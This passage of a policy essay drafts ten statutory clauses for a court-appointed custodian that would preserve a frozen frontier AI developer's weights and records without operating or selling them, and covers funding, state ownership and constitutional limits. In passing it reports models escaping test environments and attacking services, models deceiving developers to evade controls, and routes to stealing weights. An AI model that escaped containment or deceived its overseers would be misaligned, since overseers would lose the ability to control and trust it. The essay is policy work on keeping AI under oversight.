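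A year-long stop order would be very different from a two-week one. If the order also shut down the service, the example firm would spend its cash as fast as it would under a conservator. Its managers would probably file for Chapter 11 before the tenth month, and the judge could let them sell the weights to pay creditors. An order that named only the old company might not bind the buyer, so the government would have to attach the restriction to the models themselves or issue a new order in time.

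A stop order can therefore work without a custodian only while the firm is able and willing to pay for the pause. Outside funding would solve part of that problem, and the managers could receive it as easily as a conservator could.

### The argument over state control

Much of the public argument has been about owning AI developers or influencing their decisions, and little of it has been about placing them under a temporary custodian. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the United States to increase its control in stages. The government would first require information about new models, then attach conditions to their release, and later bring developers into classified and military work. It would take ownership only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. Because an outright takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability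 and the Constitution, the article predicts that developers will remain private but operate under rules more like those for defense contractors.

Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and smaller government stakes. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserved support, which he thinks competition does better. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is strong against a conservator who runs a developer for years and picks its research projects. It is weaker against a halt to research, because nobody would be picking projects, although the halt would also stop the discoveries that Thierer wants competition to produce.

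A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund once they had $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-person commission would run the fund. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, discusses the bill in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* and argues that control matters more than revenue. He favors at least a "golden share", which gives a government special power over a company's decisions, and perhaps regulating the largest developers as public utilities.

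Some members of the Trump administration have also considered stakes. In June, Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares of AI companies into individual investment accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national fund. OpenAI had first suggested the idea, but executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. Republican senators also had doubts, and Cynthia Lummis called the proposal a "head-scratcher".

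*The Shareholder's Brake*, from the anonymous newsletter scenarica, argues that ownership could make the government less willing to order a freeze. A government that owns part of a bank wants the bank to be profitable, both as owner and as regulator. An AI regulator, however, may have to delay a profitable model because it is dangerous, and the government's own shares would then fall in value. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group the newsletter cites, worries that officials would enforce safety rules less strictly to protect the investment. Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran a federal program to support chip manufacturing, raised a similar concern about the government's stake in Intel, asking whether officials would set policy as "national stewards" or "corporate shareholders."

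After a 12-month freeze, restarting the example firm would be worth about $54 billion instead of $100 billion. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose $2.3 billion on paper, and one with half the shares would lose $23 billion. Sanders's commission would face this conflict directly, because the bill gives it both public safety and financial solvency as goals.

The newsletter probably overstates the difference between owning and taxing. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker's view that the 21 percent corporate tax already works somewhat like a 21 percent share of profits. A government without stock would still collect less tax if a freeze reduced a developer's earnings. Ownership makes the loss more visible, since the share price could fall on the day of the order. But Avi-Yonah also expects voters to blame a government that owned part of a developer whose models caused serious harm,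 which might make officials more careful.

A conservator could create the same conflict even if Congress never intended the government to own any of the firm. Public money is the most likely way to keep a frozen firm out of receivership, and the Treasury took stock in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in return for supporting them. On similar terms, the department paying for the freeze would make money when the freeze ended.

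## Drafting a mandate to preserve without operating

A conservator would be under pressure to restart a frozen developer's research, and a receiver would have to sell what the research had produced. Congress could avoid both problems by creating a preservation-only custodian, who would keep the assets safe and ready for a restart but could not sell them or advance the work. No published bill appears to create such an office, so the ten clauses below are a design exercise. Most borrow from existing law, and a few reverse it.

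### When and why the custodian takes over

> Clause 1. The custodian shall safeguard the developer's frontier models, research records and ability to resume work until the freeze ends. The custodian shall neither advance frontier development nor sell the developer's assets to pay its debts.

Section 4617 of the U.S. Code lets a conservator "preserve and conserve" a firm's assets, but combines this with the power to carry on the business. Clause 1 keeps only the power to preserve, because a custodian who could also carry on the business could decide that the best way to preserve an AI developer was to let it finish its next model.

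The order that starts a freeze should state publicly what danger it addresses and which law it relies on. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the government did not publish its June directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models or state its legal basis. Courts would struggle to review such an order, and a custodian can't tell when a danger has passed if nobody wrote down what it was.

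> Clause 2. A federal court may appoint the custodian, even if the developer is solvent, when the developer (a) willfully disobeys a final order to stop; (b) hides weights or records, or refuses an inspection; (c) consents through its board; or (d) loses control of a frontier model or its weights, and an order to its managers would not contain the danger.

The first three grounds come from section 4617 and don't depend on the firm's finances, so there is no need to wait for a dangerous but profitable company to run out of money.

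Fines alone may not make a profitable company obey a shutdown order, because paying them could cost less than a long shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer that ignored an emergency shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, or $600 million a month, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The monthly total is half of what the example firm's service earns after its direct costs.

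The fourth ground draws on two bills. According to Anadolu Agency, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act if a model gained unauthorized access to its own weights, or if its unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, defines a "critical safety incident" by four triggers. Three require no harm, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*: unauthorized access to weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model.

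These triggers are too loose to justify a takeover on their own. According to the post, the last one covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. OpenAI's models did that in July, and the company then paused some of its training. Clause 2 therefore also requires evidence that an order to the managers would not be enough.

### What the custodian must and must not do

> Clause 3. The custodian shall (a) find and secure every copy of the frozen models' weights; (b) keep the research records complete and log all access to them; and (c) keep the developer able to resume training within 90 days of receiving permission.

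The word "shall" comes from the receiver's part of section 4617. Courts have read the conservator's "may" as permission, so a custodian whose mandate said only "may" could neglect the weights without breaking the law.

Finding every copy of a model's weights could be difficult. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that developers usually train a frontier model with many copies of its weights on different hardware, and save many versions during training. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. A theft might not appear even in perfect logs, because attackers could reconstruct weights from signals that the chips give off. The developer's own staff could copy the weights much more easily than outsiders, so the custodian should require two people to approve any access.

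According to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), private developers acting alone may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. The custodian should therefore be able to ask federal security agencies to help guard the models, but should not let those agencies use them.

The duty to keep records guards against a problem that arose at the Palisades reactor, where engineers couldn't at first rule out damage during the idle years. The duty to stay ready has no close precedent, since a license to possess a closed reactor doesn't require the owner to keep it in working order. The 90-day limit is a guess, but a number lets a court check whether the custodian is complying. The custodian could test its readiness twice a year, for example, by loading a saved model and confirming that the training system still works, without training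 the model further.

> Clause 4. The custodian shall not, and shall not let anyone else, (a) train a frontier model or use one for AI research; (b) transfer the frozen weights outside the secured sites; or (c) delete weights or records without a court order.

The ban on training is modeled on the license for a closed reactor, which forbids operation. The ban also covers research use of existing models, because a developer's best model can do much of the work of improving the next one. The ban on transfers reverses the power in section 4617 to move any asset without consent, because a custodian could use that power to sell the weights to a rival.

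Hardware could help enforce the ban on transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and an oversight body holds the key to using them elsewhere. Locking would not stop a developer from misusing the model inside its own systems, so the legal ban on research use would still be necessary. Because locking has to begin during training, it is more useful for future models than for those a developer already has.

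The rule on deletion protects the owners from an official who panics, and the public from managers who want to destroy evidence. A court should be reluctant to order deletion as a safety measure. *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a judge could order the destruction of the only copy the company knew about while a stolen copy survived.

### Who pays during the freeze

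> Clause 5. The custodian may let the developer continue to serve released models to existing customers, unless the freeze order names those models.

This clause follows insurance run-off and keeps a freeze from destroying income when the service is not the source of the danger. If one feature is dangerous, the custodian could use the graduated steps in the AI Kill Switch Act, which include disabling a single capability, reducing the system's computing power, and moving dependent services to an earlier model.

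> Clause 6. A public freeze fund shall pay the reasonable costs that the developer can't cover with revenue from its service. The government shall receive no stock or share of later profits in return.

The clause is modeled on the Treasury's promise to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and is meant to keep the example firm from running out of cash in its tenth month. It leaves out the stock that the Treasury took in exchange, because owning stock could give the government a financial reason to end the freeze early.

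Congress should also forbid officials to convert the payments into stock later. In August 2025, the government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Much of that money came from grants that Intel had been promised but not yet paid, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026).

Clause 5 greatly affects the fund's cost. With its service off, the example firm needs $12 billion for a year. If the service keeps running and loses 5 percent of its income each month, it earns about $11 billion over the year, and the fund supplies only about $1 billion.

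> Clause 7. The custodian shall preserve the weights and records even if doing so would reduce what creditors recover. If creditors recover less than they would have from a liquidation on the day of the custodian's appointment, the fund shall pay them the difference.

Section 4617 sets a similar minimum for creditors when a receiver moves part of a firm to a successor entity. Here the minimum keeps creditors from pushing for a quick sale. The court should settle the day-one value within the first month or two, while the evidence is fresh. Creditors would argue for a high figure and the fund for a low one.

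> Clause 8. During the freeze, neither insolvency nor unpaid debts shall require the appointment of a receiver, and nobody may start a bankruptcy case for the developer without the court's permission. Suppliers may not cancel their contracts while the fund is paying them.

This overrides the 60-day rule in section 4617 and rules out ordinary bankruptcy as a second route to a sale. The ban on cancellation extends the 45-day stay that suppliers face under a conservator, but only for suppliers who are being paid.

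### How a freeze ends

> Clause 9. The freeze lasts six months. The court may renew it up to three times, for six months each, if the government proves that the danger remains. Only Congress may extend it beyond two years.

A fixed deadline for the freeze would force a decision, which nothing has done for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Creditors and employees could plan around it. But the danger might outlast the deadline, and managers who disliked the restart conditions could wait for the freeze to expire.

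A court can extend a freeze when the evidence supports it, though judges often defer to the government on security. Repeated short renewals would also encourage a habit of waiting one more month. Each renewal request should therefore include the total cost since the freeze began and the government's earlier predictions of when it would end.

Congress has more authority to decide whether the public should keep paying, but it may not act in time. In September 2026, the House had one week left before breaking until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A freeze that needed a vote that autumn could have lapsed because nobody scheduled one. Clause 9 therefore has a court decide the early renewals and gives Congress two years to prepare for its own decision.

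If Congress does nothing by then, the developer should go back to its owners. This could release a dangerous model by default, but the alternative would let Congress destroy a company by failing to vote. The government could still ask a court for a separate order covering particular weights.

> Clause 10. The court shall end custody by (a) returning the developer to its owners when the grounds for custody no longer exist; (b) permitting a restart when the developer has met the conditions in the freeze order; or (c) ordering liquidation. In a liquidation, the frozen weights and the records needed to recreate them shall not count as the developer's assets.

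The owners could get the company back before it is allowed to resume training. Suppose the court appointed the custodian because the chief executive had ignored a stop order. Once the board replaced the chief executive, the new managers could run the company while the stop order remained in force.

The freeze order should list restart conditions that an outsider can test. It might allow a restart only after the developer has fixed the flaw that let a model escape and an independent team has tried for 60 days to repeat the escape and failed. A condition such as "the developer has become safe" would be too vague for a court to apply. The first training runs after the restart should be small, with examiners on site.

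Restarting some models might never be lawful. A bill unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If such a ban passed, paying researchers to stay ready for forbidden work would be pointless, and the court should end the mandate in some way other than a restart.

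The rule for liquidation is copied from a sentence in section 4617, under which a housing-finance company's charter "shall not be considered an asset" of the company. Applying that rule to model weights would let a receiver sell the chips, buildings and customer contracts while the custodian kept the models in secure storage at the fund's expense.

Keeping the weights out of the sale would be costly. Suppose the example firm's service is off for a year, the fund pays all the firm's bills, and the court then orders liquidation. At a decay rate of 5 percent a month, the assets other than weights, code and records fall from $26 billion to about $14 billion. With the $10 billion in cash, creditors recover $24 billion of the $40 billion they are owed. Immediately liquidating everything would have repaid them in full, so the fund owes them $16 billion on top of the $12 billion it has already spent.

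If the court had ordered the same liquidation on the first day, the fund would have owed creditors only $4 billion. The government has paid an extra $24 billion to keep a restart possible for a year. That could be reasonable if a restart were likely, but not if nobody expected the developer to reopen.

### Comparison with ARI's blueprint

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI regulation, in August 2026. The plan would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would require them to meet federal safety standards and would give senior officials an emergency power to stop dangerous work.

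| | ARI's emergency power | The draft clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Activities it can stop | Development, internal use and release | Training, research use and transfers, plus any service the order names |
| Evidence | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | One of the four grounds in clause 2 |
| Who runs the company | Its managers | The custodian |
| Duty to preserve weights | None | Clauses 3 and 4 |
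| Money during the halt | None | A public fund |
| Time limit | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for more | Six months, renewable |

Under ARI's plan, an order takes effect at once. If the government goes to court within 72 hours, the order stays in force while the judges consider it, but it lapses if they don't rule within a fixed period. The plan expires after nine years unless Congress renews it.

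ARI's procedure is better for the first days of a crisis, when the managers are probably the only people who know how to shut the systems down safely. The draft could adopt it by letting the same officials install a temporary custodian for 72 hours while they apply to the court. A full custodian would be necessary only if the managers disobeyed or could not contain the danger, or if the board consented because the company could not afford the halt.

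The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in a House committee.

### Legal limits on the draft

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might treat licenses for AI models and secrecy rules for AI research. It doesn't consider custodians, but much of its analysis applies to them.

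They conclude that Congress has to explicitly grant the power to preserve a firm without operating it. Courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and no existing agency has general authority over frontier AI. The Defense Production Act would be a poor substitute, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to restrict what companies make. A president who created this custodian by executive order would probably lose in court.

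The statute should also define its main terms, because leaving them to agency rules can take too long. An agency can wait over 200 days for approval to collect standard information from ten or more companies. Mark and Scher recommend exempting AI regulators from the usual public comment period and White House review.

Free speech is a harder problem. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, which are instructions to a machine, but probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another. They warn that an outright moratorium on development could come close to a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts allow such restraints only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

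A licensing system has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge if it includes clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. The draft has most of these, but it would also need deadlines for the court's rulings. The draft bans training runs and transfers of weights but leaves researchers free to publish general ideas. Securing the developer's code is riskier, because the code contains algorithms. The custodian could enforce employees' existing confidentiality agreements, but a court might hold a government custodian to a stricter standard than a private employer.

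In their September 2025 analysis, Mark and Scher could say that no one had demonstrated AI causing destruction. The attacks by OpenAI's models in July 2026 give the government better evidence, though a judge could still find that hacking five services is not irreparable harm to the nation.

A developer would normally be entitled to a hearing before it lost control of its business. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. But courts have let officials seize diseased food first and hear from its owner later. By the same reasoning, a 72-hour emergency appointment would probably be lawful if a hearing followed quickly.

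A freeze on a single company also needs a written reason for treating it differently from its rivals. The Supreme Court sided with a homeowner when a village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for a water connection but had asked other owners for only 15 feet. Mark and Scher expect few developers to win by claiming unequal treatment unless the government acts arbitrarily. They leave aside compensation for taking property, which the owners of a solvent developer would very likely demand.

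### Objections to the draft

One objection is that fixed prohibitions could do harm in an emergency. Suppose thieves steal a copy of a frozen, unreleased model and use it to attack hospitals. The original might be the best tool for finding the flaws the stolen copy exploits, but the custodian may have to retrain it for that job, which clause 4 forbids.

The draft could address this with a narrow exception. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes requiring "two keys" for decisions that can't be undone. The custodian and a judge would both have to approve, and each approval would cover a stated defensive purpose and last no more than 72 hours. The custodian could act alone to cut the power, disconnect the network or move weights between secured sites, because these steps are reversible. The paper also counts letting a system run faster than people can respond as giving up control, so the exception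 should not let the model act unsupervised. A judge might still refuse a request that would have saved lives, but without a second approval, a series of exceptions that each looked reasonable could end the freeze in practice.

The custodian would also face pressure to use what it holds. It would control idle chips, experienced researchers and perhaps the most capable model in the country, and an intelligence agency or the Treasury could easily find good uses for them. The government already owns stakes in 40 companies, and Klaassen describes these stakes as attempts to gain control with no plan for leaving.

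Several features of the draft reduce this risk. The government gets no stock, the two-person rule makes secret use harder, and the court could check the access log to see whether anyone had broken the rules. The custodian should receive a fixed salary, so that they would not earn more from a longer freeze or a restart. Having a judge appoint the custodian also helps, because the President can remove the head of an agency like the FHFA at will. None of this would stop Congress from changing the law so that the models could be used.

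Outside funding may be the draft's weakest point, since a government can end a freeze by no longer paying for it, without deciding the danger has passed. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, as WLRN reported. Members of Congress who oppose bailouts would also object.

Congress could make the money more secure by collecting it in advance from the industry, as it does for deposit insurance. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's revenue, which has recently been running at about $68 billion a year, would raise $680 million annually. Three developers of that size would contribute about $2 billion, enough to hold the example firm for a year if its service stayed on, but not if it were shut off. A longer or stricter freeze would need a line of credit from the Treasury. Charging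 rivals is fair because they would gain customers from the freeze, but that gain would also give them a reason to lobby for freezing a competitor.

A later Congress could cancel the levy or spend the money on something else, so the fund should keep a reserve equal to 90 days of the developer's costs. If the fund's balance fell to that level, the custodian would have to return to court, and the judge could decide how to end the custodianship while there was still money to guard the weights and pay the staff.
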